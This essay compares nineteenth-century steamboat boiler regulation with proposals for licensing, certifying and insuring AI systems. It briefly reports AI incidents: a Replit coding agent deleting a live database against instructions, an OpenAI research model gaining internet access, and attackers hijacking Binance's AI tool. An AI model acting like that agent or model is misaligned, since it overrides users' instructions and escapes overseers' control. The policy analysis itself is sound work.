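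Suppose a developer wanted approval for the system that drafts a hospital's letters to patients. It might first test the system on old records, with no patients involved, and then try it in two or three hospitals where a doctor checks every letter. Next it would compare the system's mistakes with those in letters written by staff. An agency would then decide whether to allow wider use, and on what conditions. If the trials were inconclusive, the agency would refuse approval, whereas under the voluntary arrangements a developer can release a model unless somebody persuades it not to.

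The 1852 law placed the burden similarly, since inspectors had to examine a boiler and be satisfied that it was safe before its first use. The case for doing this with AI is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because no agency can recall them once thousands of people have copied them, whereas inspectors who found a cracked boiler could order repairs.

Requiring approval would delay release, however. Drug trials often take years, and a model might be obsolete before its trials ended. In the meantime, people who would have benefited from it would go without. A general-purpose model also has no single use for an agency to approve. It might be more practical to require approval only for models above some level of capability, or only for dangerous uses such as running a power grid. Even then, a rule that applies on release would not cover how a developer uses the model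 internally before then.

### Standards that go out of date

A common objection to certification is that legislators write a standard for the machines they know, and the machines then change. Sometimes legislators also don't understand the existing machines well. In 1838 Congress required steamboats to connect the wheel to the rudder with iron rods or chains, because the usual hemp ropes could burn through in a fire. According to Mashaw, this made boats so hard to steer that Congress repealed the requirement in 1843. For nearly five years, the rule had made boats that followed it more dangerous.

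AI changes much faster than steamboats did. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the changes legislators had to make before passing it. A standard that named particular tests or training methods in 2021 would look outdated now.

Defenders of certification can reply that a legislature does not have to write every detail. In 1852 Congress gave the Board of Supervising Inspectors the power to make rules for the local inspectors, and the Board met three times before its first annual meeting in 1853. It soon adopted rules more specific than the statute's on how a boiler's diameter should affect its working pressure. In 1854, without waiting for a new law, it told inspectors to reject boilers in which steam pressed directly on the soft alloys that Congress had required.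 Experiments at the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had shown that pressure could squeeze out the metals that melted first, leaving metal that melted at too high a temperature.

Mashaw also finds that the Board preferred performance rules, which prescribe what equipment has to do, to design rules, which prescribe how to build it. The chain requirement was a design rule. A performance version might have required steering gear that would survive a fire, leaving shipbuilders to find a way that did not spoil the steering. Inventors kept bringing the Board new gauges, alarms and lifeboats. It recommended some and rejected others, but made clear that approving one device did not exclude others that worked as well. This let the technology improve and avoided giving one inventor a monopoly.

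The Board's flexibility had limits, though. It could add detail to the statute but not change it, and the statute set the 110-pound figure. From 1853 the Board asked Congress for amendments, and in 1856 it drafted a bill of 28 sections, but by 1860 Congress had enacted none of its proposals. The Board also had no budget for experiments, so in 1858 it had to ask the Secretary of the Treasury for money to test fire-retardant materials. He agreed, and the tests showed that so-called fire-retardant paints, which inspectors might otherwise have kept trusting, were ineffective.

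The EU has tried to build some of this flexibility into the AI Act. The European Commission can, without a new law, update the assessment procedures to keep up with technical progress and require outside assessment for uses where developers now assess themselves. The requirements are also mostly about performance. For example, developers must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to work out what that means in practice. A developer that follows their standards is legally presumed to have complied.

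But those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments have only postponed the problem. It is hard to judge whether the Act demands too much while so much of the detail is missing. But she seems to be right about the amendments, since a company that makes CV-sorting software still has no agreed figure for how accurate its product must be.

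## The case for holding the owner responsible

A company that had to pay for the harm its CV-sorting software did could work out how much care was worth taking without an official figure for accuracy, and it would know its product better than any inspector. Likewise, a steamboat's owner hired the engineer, bought the boilers and chose the captain, so licensing engineers or certifying boilers would regulate only part of what he controlled. If he had to pay for explosions, he could look for the cheapest way to prevent them, whether that was a better engineer, thicker boiler plate or a rule against racing.

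Suppose a separately powered feed pump costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of an explosion over the life of a boat from 2 percent to 1 percent. If an explosion would do $200,000 of harm to passengers, the pump prevents $2,000 of harm on average, and an owner who expects to pay for all of that harm will buy one. But if a court could seize only $40,000 from him, the pump saves him just $400 in expected damages. If the chance that anybody sues and wins is also only one in four, it saves him $100. He also has his own boat to protect, but that was a reason to be careful before there was any law.

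Owners said this reason was enough. The Senate Committee on Commerce disagreed in 1840, pointing out that most owners ran their boats through agents, who might measure their own success by the dividends. It added that insurance reduced the owner's risk "without abating that of the public". The committee wanted inspection, but its argument also supports liability, which makes the owner pay for the public's losses.

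### What owners and crews had to answer for

In 1838 the U.S. Congress made owners and masters liable for damage to passengers' property from an explosion or engine failure if they had failed to hire enough skilled engineers. Mashaw says the clause also covers injuries, but it mentions only property.

Another clause helped injured passengers more. A person suing for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant was careless, which is hard when the boiler is in pieces and the engineer may be dead. Congress made the explosion prima facie evidence of negligence, so a court would presume that the owner or his crew had been careless unless he showed otherwise. This was weaker than strict liability, under which an owner pays however careful he has been.

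According to White, Representative Timothy Childs had proposed fining the owner $5,000 for every death in an explosion, but the Senate replaced the fine with the presumption of negligence. The fine for the *Moselle*, where about 150 people died, would have been $750,000. Very few owners could have paid that much, given that the *Great Western*, a new lake steamer that burned in 1839, had cost $100,000 to build.

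The Act's harshest penalty applied to the crew. Any captain, engineer, pilot or other person employed on board whose misconduct, negligence or inattention caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labor. An owner who stayed ashore risked only his money, even if he had hired a cheap engineer.

### Eighteen prosecutions in ten years

In his 1848 report, Edmund Burke counted 18 cases that federal prosecutors had brought under the Act in its first decade. Nine ended in convictions, eight in acquittals or dismissals, and one was undecided. The government then remitted all or part of the penalties for six of the nine convicted defendants, so only three bore the full penalty. By comparison, the rates that Langlois and colleagues calculate imply about 99 boiler explosions and nearly 790 deaths on the western rivers alone from 1839 to 1848.

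Burke's informants told him that juries would not convict a master or engineer of manslaughter for simple negligence. A later trial, *United States v. Farnham* (1853), in the federal circuit court in New York, shows why a jury might hesitate. The steamboat *Reindeer* had exploded while landing passengers on the Hudson. Her captain, Charles Farnham, had not ordered the safety valve opened, although the 1838 Act required it to be opened at every stop. The judge told the jurors that even slight negligence was enough to convict if it had caused the explosion. He also rejected the common belief that the engineer ran his department independently of the captain.

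But the judge called Farnham skilful and prudent, and experienced witnesses had testified that opening the furnace doors lowered the pressure faster than opening the valve. The jurors also had to be satisfied that the closed valve, rather than a hidden flaw in the boiler, had caused the deaths. They asked the judge to explain the law again, deliberated for another hour and could not agree.

Civil suits should have been easier to win, but Langlois and colleagues report that passengers brought few of them, partly because of attitudes toward lawsuits and partly because some owners were judgment-proof, meaning that they had too little property to pay what a court might award. An explosion made this worse by wrecking the boat, which was often the owner's most valuable property. Under the common law, a person's claim for injuries also generally died with him. In 1848 the Maine Legislature made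 steamboat and railroad owners liable for deaths caused by the ignorance or gross neglect of the people in charge, but not every state had such a law.

The presumption of negligence could work when somebody did sue. Frederick King, a former waiter on the steamboat *New World*, was traveling free from Sacramento to San Francisco in June 1851 when a boiler flue burst, scalded him and disabled him for life. The owners pointed out that the boilers had passed state and federal inspection. The federal inspector had allowed 35 pounds of steam, and the owners said the boat had been carrying only 23. But the boat had been competing with another to reach the next landing first and pick up 25 to 50 passengers. One witness had seen the engineer run to a window ten or fifteen times to look at the boat behind.

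The presumption required the owners to prove that the crew had been careful. Otherwise, King would have had to prove carelessness, even though the people who knew most about the pressure worked for the owners. In *Steamboat New World et al. v. King*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the owners had failed to prove the crew's care and upheld King's award of $2,500.

### Burke's contrary advice

Burke concluded that Congress should strengthen civil liability, even though it had achieved so little, because he saw obvious gaps in the 1838 version. He wanted the heirs of dead passengers to be able to sue and each shareholder in a steamboat company to be liable for damages awarded against it. Mashaw thinks these changes might have made liability a substantially stronger deterrent.

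The first would certainly have mattered, since the worst accidents produced the most claims that nobody could bring. The second would have affected few western boats at the time. Langlois and colleagues report that corporations owned no boats there in 1840 and only 6.5 percent by 1860. Most owners were individuals or partners with no company to shield them from liability, but a passenger still could not collect $200,000 from five merchants who did not have it.

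Burke also heard that the presumption of negligence had driven "worthy and enterprizing" owners out of business and left steamboats to less responsible men. This was hearsay, and the small number of lawsuits counts against it. But it could happen, because an owner with a house and savings has more to lose in a lawsuit than one who has neither.

Congress chose inspection and licensing in 1852 but kept liability alongside them. The new law made the owner, the master and the vessel liable for the full damage to passengers when it resulted from a breach of the safety rules or a known defect. Passengers could also sue a careless engineer or pilot personally. The law seems to have left the presumption of negligence in place, although Langlois and colleagues write that Congress removed it at the owners' urging. The 1852 Act repealed only earlier provisions that it suspended or that were inconsistent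 with it, and in 1881 a federal court in Louisiana, in *Posey v. Scoville and others*, still treated an explosion as prima facie evidence of negligence.

An owner with a certificate could still lose a lawsuit. In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co*, a New York court held that complying with the federal steamboat laws was not in itself a defense. Owners therefore still had a reason to fix faults that the inspectors had missed.

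### Insurers as private inspectors

Burke expected insurers to do much of the work that others wanted government inspectors to do. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has good reason to examine the boiler first, charge more for a bad one and refuse the worst. It can also change its requirements without waiting for Congress. Burke noted that insurers of steam vessels were already imposing stricter safety requirements.

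He may have been too hopeful. Mashaw cites evidence that by 1842 underwriters had stopped covering steamboats for losses from boiler explosions. This insurance had covered the owner's loss of his boat, not passengers' injuries. Without it, owners had more reason to prevent explosions because they bore the whole loss of the boat, but no insurer had a financial reason to inspect their boilers.

Boiler insurance developed mainly on land, and first in Britain. In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded an association in Manchester that employed its own inspectors. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. One of Fairbairn's aims was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association at first refused to insure the boilers it inspected,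 arguing that insurance would make owners careless, but customers wanted an inspector who would lose money if he was wrong. Rival insurance companies appeared from 1859, and in 1864 the association had to start offering its own guarantee.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought combined insurance and inspection to the United States in 1866. It served mostly factories, and its inspectors' records are useful evidence about the condition of boilers. It started too late to show whether private insurance could have made the 1852 law unnecessary.

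### Britain's boilers on land

Britain is a better comparison because Parliament regulated boilers on passenger steamships but left most boilers on land to their owners, the courts and private inspectors. Explosions on land killed 486 people in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Some of the increase came from better records and wider use of steam, but Bartrip finds that deaths rose faster than the horsepower of land engines.

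The main weakness of private inspection was that owners could decline it. In 1870 the chief engineer of one insurer estimated that private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, out of 100,000 to 200,000 in use. Careful owners were probably the most likely to sign up. Some owners insured a boiler for as little as £100 to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not inspect it. Inspectors also could not shut down a dangerous boiler. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company knew of boilers that had kept working after his company rejected them, sometimes with disastrous consequences.

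Lawsuits did little to make up for this. Most victims were working people who could not afford to sue. Under the rule of common employment, a worker also had no claim against his employer for an injury caused by a fellow worker's carelessness, and the man minding the boiler was usually a fellow worker. Coroners' juries heard little expert evidence and almost always called the deaths accidental. One boilermaker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

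That committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would take less care if an official was responsible for their boilers. It recommended abolishing the doctrine of common employment and making the owner of a burst boiler prove that the cause was beyond his control, much as Congress had done in 1838. The committee was hardly neutral, since its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. Parliament did not shift the burden of proof, nor did it give trade unions the government examination and certification they wanted for the men who minded boilers. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for official inquiries after explosions.

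Deaths fell anyway, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year between 1881 and 1885, while the number of boilers kept growing. So a country could make boilers much safer without compulsory government inspection. How much insurers contributed is less clear. Bartrip lists several other possible causes, including the switch from wrought iron to mild steel, better riveting and an 1880 law that made it easier for workers to sue. He thinks private inspection was never effective in controlling explosions, because most owners did not use it.

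### Licensing the company that trains a model

AI often has no single equivalent of the steamboat owner, and the developer and the deployer can each blame the other when something goes wrong. Many proposals focus on the developer because a flaw in its model can affect every deployer.

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would have licensed companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, companies would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue.

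The framework never became law. The senators' 2025 bill required federal testing instead of a license, but Congress had not passed it by late 2026. Sam Altman, who had asked for licensing in 2023, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

As with engineers, the threat of losing a license can deter a company that has too little money to fear a lawsuit, and an agency can act before anybody gets hurt. The threat is weaker against a very large developer. If thousands of hospitals and businesses depend on its models, officials may be as reluctant to close it as juries were to convict steamboat captains.

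### Making AI companies pay

The European Union has gone furthest toward strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and national laws must apply it to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The second presumption closely resembles the American rule of 1838.

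The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A patient injured by a faulty medical system could claim under it, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by CV-sorting software could not claim for the lost job. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had led to harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

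The United States has no federal liability law for AI. Injured people rely on state negligence and defective-product laws, and courts are still working out whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided the case. Senators Durbin and Hawley proposed a federal product liability law for AI in September 2025, but Congress has not enacted it.

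Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The judge in Captain Farnham's trial took a similar view of captains who blamed an independent engineer. The California law does not make defendants automatically liable, though. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or did not cause the harm.

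*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, argues for strict liability for harms from advanced AI, and for punitive damages when an accident could easily have been far worse. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion. A court would add roughly $100 million to the award, the expected cost of the larger disaster. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But a court would have to estimate the probability of the larger disaster, and American courts generally award punitive damages only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

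### Compulsory insurance

If a company might not be able to pay for the harm it causes, a government can require it to buy insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission left it out of its 2022 proposals. Existing requirements mostly concern vehicles. California requires companies testing driverless cars to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent funds. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car must first compensate the victims of a crash and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to find out whether the software, the sensors or the owner caused the crash.

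A general insurance requirement would work only if insurers were willing to sell it, and some have been pulling back, much as steamboat underwriters did by 1842. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted exclusions for claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes the industry's standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other firms see an opportunity. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for them, which is close to Hartford's method. If a government made insurance compulsory while few insurers offered it, it would in effect be banning some AI systems.

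### How liability could prove sufficient

It should be possible to test whether liability works for ordinary harms, such as a hospital letter that gives the wrong dose. If it does, most people with serious injuries will be able to identify the responsible company, bring a claim and collect the money. Insurers will charge more for badly tested systems, and some developers will fix or delay a product because of the higher premiums. The best evidence would be a larger fall in injuries where a government had strengthened liability than in similar places where it had not, provided that no new inspection rules could explain the difference.

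The 1838 Act does not meet this standard. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the law on explosions or deaths. But they tested the whole Act, including its weak inspections, and the courts had hardly enforced the liability provisions. Their result is evidence against liability that is rarely enforced, but much weaker evidence against the version Burke wanted.

Even if liability worked for ordinary injuries, that would not show that it works for the largest risks. A developer worth $300 billion would lose the same amount in a $300 billion disaster as in one ten times as large, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. To rely on liability alone for such risks, a government would need evidence that the developer had enough insurance or other funds to cover them, or that courts were already making developers pay for those risks in cases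 about smaller accidents. No developer has shown that it has enough funds, and no court has yet adopted Weil's method.

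## Whether accidents come from people or from machines

An owner who has to pay for explosions can decide whether to spend money on a better engineer or a better boiler. A government that licenses or certifies makes that choice for everyone, so it needs to know what causes the accidents. Licensing looks like the better use of its inspectors if most accidents start with careless operators, and certification does if most start with bad machines.

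### What contemporaries counted

In an 1840 report submitted by Senator Ruggles, the Senate Commerce Committee counted 272 steamboat accidents in the United States and tried to sort them by cause. Boiler explosions and collapsed flues accounted for 103 of the accidents (38 percent) and 886 of the 1,921 deaths (46 percent). Snags, fires, storms and collisions caused most of the other accidents.

The committee listed nine causes of explosions without saying how common each one was. Five concerned equipment: badly designed boilers, poor materials and workmanship, worn-out boilers, too few safety valves, and missing or faulty steam gauges. Three concerned the crew: overloading the safety valve, failing to clean mud and salt out of the boiler, and being ignorant, reckless or drunk. The ninth was low water, which the committee blamed on either an inattentive crew or a lack of instruments.

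In a later British count, *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten had collected reports of 1,046 explosions on land and water by 1866. The explosions had killed 4,076 people. He warned that many of the assigned causes were doubtless wrong.

| Assigned cause | Explosions | Share of the 649 with an assigned cause |
|---|---|---|
| Worn-out, corroded or damaged boilers | 145 | 22% |
| Excess pressure from wedged or overweighted valves, and other carelessness | 137 | 21% |
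| Faulty construction or fittings, or neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapsed internal tubes, usually too weak | 119 | 18% |
| Low water, deposits or badly set boilers | 114 | 18% |
| Outside events such as lightning | 9 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 397 | |

The three rows that mainly concern the boiler add up to 389 explosions, or 60 percent of those with an assigned cause, compared with 21 percent for plain carelessness. But the uncertain cases could put carelessness first. Its share of all explosions would be 51 percent if it caused every uncertain case and 13 percent if it caused none. Marten was chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, so he had a commercial reason to notice faults that an inspector could find.

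The categories of cause are a bigger problem than the missing data. When a corroded boiler explodes, the accident can be blamed on the machine or on whoever decided to keep using it. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* attributed a very large proportion of explosions to carelessness or mismanagement rather than original construction. Its examples included a bungled patch and a boiler whose internal braces had been removed and not replaced. Marten could have listed both under faulty construction or neglected repairs. The two sources may have disagreed more about how to classify the causes than about what happened to the boilers.

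A boiler bursts when the pressure inside exceeds its strength, so an investigator can nearly always blame either one. Benjamin Silliman blamed both. He pointed to weak materials, and he also headed the board that examined the steamboat *New England*, which exploded in Connecticut in October 1833. The Unionist's *Steamer New-England* reported the board's finding that the sole cause was immense steam pressure "through the negligence of the engineer". Demar writes in *The Steamboat New England* that the disaster killed thirteen people and that the engineer was a substitute. A license requirement might well have kept him out of the engine room, but a stronger boiler might also have withstood the pressure.

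The *Caledonia* is a better example of a machine failing by itself. She burst her boilers on the Mississippi in April 1830, four miles after her last stop. The Patent Office account in *1830 — Apr 18, steamer Caledonia boiler explosion* reports that nine people died and that she was heavily laden, was not racing and was carrying an ordinary amount of steam. It attributes the explosion to an original defect in one boiler, which a pressure test might have found but an examination of the engineer would not have.

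Even this finding needs some caution, because the engineer died in the explosion and could not describe what he had been doing. White also finds that newspapers of the period blamed a defective boiler whenever nobody could trace the explosion to the engineer, so only some of the defects they reported had actually been found.

### Low water at landings

Bernhardt reports that most scientific and practical men considered low water in the boiler the main hazard, and Langlois and colleagues find that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The Senate committee had similar figures from Britain, where 19 of 23 steamer explosions happened while the boat was stopping or just as its engine started, and only three while it was under way.

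The feed pump stopped with the engine at landings, as described earlier. Landings were also dangerous because passengers crowded to one side to watch or get off, which made the boat lean. A western boat's boilers lay side by side and were joined by pipes, so when the boat leaned, water ran from the higher boilers into the lower ones.

A very slight lean was enough to uncover the flues. In a row of seven boilers, each 42 inches across, the middle of the outermost boiler is at least 126 inches from the middle of the row. With one inch of water over the flues, they start to come out of the water when that boiler rises an inch, which takes a lean of 1 in 126, or less than half a degree. The four inches of water that Congress required in 1852 would have allowed a lean of nearly two degrees.

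The *Concordia*, which exploded in Louisiana in September 1848, may have been a case of this. Investigators quoted in *1848 — Sep 17, steamer Concordia flue/boiler explosion* concluded from the state of the boilers that the water had been low. But they also heard that the second engineer had left plenty of water in the boilers when he went off watch half an hour earlier. The investigators thought the boat might have leaned to starboard, which uncovered the flues on the other side.

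A good engineer could guard against low water by filling the boilers higher before a landing, damping the fires, and keeping passengers or cargo from tipping the boat. On some boats he could also uncouple the paddle wheels and keep the engine running to drive the pump. But he had to remember all this at every stop, often at night. The 1838 Act required the safety valve to be opened at every stop. The Senate committee complained that this let the water boil away faster if nobody was pumping in more, and Mashaw agrees that the rule may have backfired.

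The doctor pump made the job much easier. Once an owner had bought one, a mediocre engineer could manage a landing that had previously needed a good one. But it did not stop water from running to the low side of a leaning boat, and someone still had to use it properly. No pump could feed boilers through a shut valve, for example. White describes how the assistant engineer of the towboat *Grampus* fell asleep in 1828 with a valve shut and the boilers running dry. When he woke and opened it, cold water hit white-hot metal and all six boilers exploded.

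So the same accident could count as a failure by the engineer, who let the water fall, or a failure of the machine, which could not supply itself with water at a dock. Captain Haldeman, who had complained in 1830 about engineers' arithmetic, seems to have thought it was both. In December 1850 he saw the *Knoxville* explode at a New Orleans wharf. According to Bernhardt, he was especially annoyed that the boat's engineer had refused that day to buy a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. Yet Haldeman proposed a law requiring owners to install an automatic alarm, the Evans safety guard.

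That was consistent, because the cause of an accident does not determine the cheapest way to prevent it. A device may be the best answer to human carelessness, and a careful engineer may notice a bad boiler before it bursts. Writing about explosions on starting, Marten doubted that overheated steam or metal could raise the pressure enough to burst a boiler unless it had already been working close to the limit of its strength. If he was right, many explosions at landings required both a lapse by the crew and a boiler with little strength to spare.

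### Racing

Few well-documented explosions were caused by racing, although newspapers and passengers often blamed it. If they were right, that would be a strong argument for controlling people. Langlois and colleagues call racing a legendary but perhaps debatable cause. Its defenders argued that a crew was more alert during a race and watched the machinery more closely.

Racing could still have been dangerous even if few explosions happened during races, because boats raced for only a small part of the time. Suppose they spent 1 percent of their running time racing, and 3 percent of explosions happened then. Racing would have about tripled the risk. The surviving records contain no reliable figure for how much time boats spent racing, so nobody can reliably calculate the actual increase.

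The mechanism is at least plausible. Crews that wanted more speed raised the steam pressure, sometimes at passengers' urging, and even the most alert engineer could not strengthen a boiler made of weak iron.

### The *Sultana*

By 1865 the government had been certifying passenger steamers and licensing their engineers and pilots for more than a decade. That April the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more people than any other American steamboat disaster. The boat was two years old and had four high-pressure boilers. Inspectors in St. Louis had certified it on April 12, fifteen days before the explosion, for 376 passengers and a working pressure of about 145 pounds per square inch.

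On the way up from New Orleans, the crew found a boiler leaking at a bulge in the plate. At Vicksburg, Mississippi, a boilermaker named R. G. Taylor wanted to replace two plates, which would have taken days. Captain J. Cass Mason, a part owner of the boat, was anxious to leave with a profitable load. He and the chief engineer, Nathan Wintringer, persuaded Taylor to rivet on a patch instead.

The patch was a quarter of an inch thick, thinner than the plate around it. For boilers 46 inches across, the formula in the 1852 Act would have allowed quarter-inch iron a working pressure of 110 × 42 ÷ 46, or about 100 pounds. But no inspector examined the repair, and the certificate still allowed 145 pounds.

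Mason was carrying Union soldiers newly released from Confederate prison camps. The army paid about $5 for each enlisted man and $10 for each officer. Army officers at Vicksburg put nearly 2,000 of them aboard, although other steamboats at the landing had room. The *Sultana* carried at least 2,100 people, including crew and other passengers. Design World puts the load at more than six times the boat's maximum capacity, which fits some of the higher estimates of the number aboard.

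Bribery may explain the crowding. Colonel Reuben Hatch, the army's chief quartermaster at Vicksburg, allegedly promised Mason a large load in return for a share of the money. Another officer, Captain George Williams, opposed moving some of the men to a rival boat because he had heard that its agents were the ones offering bribes. No court established that Hatch took a payment.

At about two in the morning on April 27, a few miles above Memphis, three of the four boilers exploded and the boat caught fire. The river was cold and in flood, and many of the soldiers were too weak from prison to swim. Estimates of the dead range from just under 1,200 to about 1,800.

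Investigators disagreed about the cause. J. J. Witzig, a supervising inspector of steamboats, blamed the patch, while others blamed low water. Design World connects the low water with the overloading, explaining that the crowded boat swayed and water washed from side to side over hot metal. The boilers' design may have contributed too. Each had 24 narrow flues, and mud from the Mississippi collected between them. Boats with similar boilers exploded the following winter.

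Mason and the engineer on watch both died. Wintringer survived, and inspectors seem to have revoked his license over the patched boiler and later restored it. The only person tried was Captain Frederic Speed, who had helped organize the loading. An army court-martial convicted him, but the army's senior lawyer overturned the verdict.

Licensing and certification were both in force, and both left gaps. The certificate described the boilers as they were on April 12, and the patch changed one of them less than two weeks later. The most direct protection against a bad patch would have been a rule suspending the certificate until an inspector approved the repair. Wintringer's license gave him a legal duty to report the damage, but Mason, the captain who wanted to leave, had no license to lose, and neither did the officers who overloaded the boat. Mason might have hesitated if captains had needed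 licenses in 1865, but this is uncertain because he was willing to sleep above the same boilers himself.

### Counting AI incidents

AI accidents have even more possible sources. A fault can begin in training, in the software built around the model, in the way a company deploys the system, or in what a user asks it to do. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. These figures come from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage, so they rise when journalists pay more attention as well as when more goes wrong. The totals also don't separate incidents by where the fault began.

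*Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), by Hilda Hadan and colleagues, classified 202 AI privacy and ethics incidents by cause, by the organization responsible and by the stage of the system's life. It found that poor organizational decisions and failures to follow the law caused many of them. This suggests looking at the companies that build and deploy AI before blaming a careless user or a faulty model. But the sample covered only privacy and ethics, and the study found that AI developers and users reported too few incidents themselves. Faults that a company fixed quietly would be missing, so the sample cannot show what share of all AI accidents begins at each stage.

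*The AI Risk Repository* (2024), by Peter Slattery and colleagues, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. The source documents attributed 51 percent of the risks to AI systems and 34 percent to humans, and placed 65 percent after deployment and 10 percent before it. These percentages measure which possible harms people chose to write about, not how often accidents happen, so a risk that has never happened counts as much as one that happens daily.

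AI accidents are also hard to classify, as steamboat accidents were. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no changes. An investigator could blame training, because the model did not follow an instruction, or system design, because the agent had the power to delete live data. She could also blame Replit for offering the product in that state, or Lemkin for trusting it. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones. Like the doctor pump, this protects a customer who makes a mistake, and it works whichever explanation is right.

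### A research model gets onto the internet

From September 20 until October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Under a licensing system, a named person might have been in charge of the training run, with the power to stop it and a duty to report the event to a regulator. If somebody had set up the network badly, an examination on computer security might have kept an unqualified person out of that job, but a license would have done little to prevent the event if the model got out through a weakness nobody knew about. OpenAI was able to stop training without a license, so a license would probably have added mainly the duty to report to somebody outside the company.

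A certificate required before release would have come too late, because this was still a research model. An inspector could have certified the training setup instead, perhaps by trying to reach the internet from inside it. But models become more capable during training, so a barrier that contained an earlier version may not contain a later one. A steamboat inspector would have had the same problem with a boiler whose pressure kept rising after the test.

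Most of the changes OpenAI reported were to the setup. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models test the containment continually. This testing deals with the problem of a certificate going out of date, but OpenAI runs the tests itself. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but somebody still has to notice the danger and give the order, which is the job a license would cover. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

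### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), The Jerusalem Post quoted the security executive Ori Segal as saying that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack.

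Licensing the staff who ran the tool might have made them more careful about what it could access and quicker to notice odd behavior. It would have protected less well against the sham interviews, since a competent person can still believe a convincing lie. A duty to report suspicious approaches might have helped more, if someone had recognized one during those months.

To certify the tool, testers would have tried to hijack it before Binance used it. If they succeeded, they could have refused approval or required a person to confirm any sensitive action. But if the attackers could have reached the money by another route, a secure tool might only have delayed them.

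Unlike rust in a boiler, attackers adapt to defenses. Thieves who find a system well defended may start deceiving its staff. The share of security incidents that begin with people or with machines therefore depends partly on which of them the defenders have neglected. If a government licensed operators because most past attacks had deceived them, the next attacks might exploit the software instead.

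### Data that would settle the question

The question is how many accidents each control would prevent, and better accident records would not be enough to answer it. Suppose inspectors had recorded every landing, along with the engineer's skill and the boat's equipment, and found these rates of explosion. The numbers are invented.

| Explosions per 100,000 landings | No doctor pump | Doctor pump |
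|---|---|---|
| Careless engineer | 10 | 2 |
| Careful engineer | 2 | 1 |

On a boat with a careless engineer and no doctor pump, either replacing the engineer or installing the pump would prevent eight explosions out of ten, and doing both would prevent nine. Supporters of licensing and supporters of certification could each truthfully claim that their policy would prevent 80 percent of the accidents, so classifying past explosions as human or mechanical failures cannot settle which policy is better. If a government had already required the pump, replacing the engineer would prevent only one more explosion per 100,000 landings, and the government would have to decide whether that was worth the cost.

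To fill in such a table for AI, researchers would need to know how often people use a system without trouble and how often something goes wrong. They would also need to know the model's version, what it had permission to do, who supervised it and what training that person had. Near misses should count too, because serious accidents may be too rare to compare. The most informative study would randomly assign trained and untrained staff to use the same AI system, with and without technical safeguards. A group of hospitals could do this with the software that drafts letters to patients. They would have doctors check every letter before it went out, and count the errors that each combination of training and safeguards let through.

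## What inspection and licensing achieved after 1852

In 1852 Congress required both yearly boiler tests and licenses for engineers, and explosions soon became much rarer. We can roughly estimate how much the law as a whole contributed, but separating the effects of the tests and the licenses is much harder because Congress imposed them together.

### What the inspectors caught

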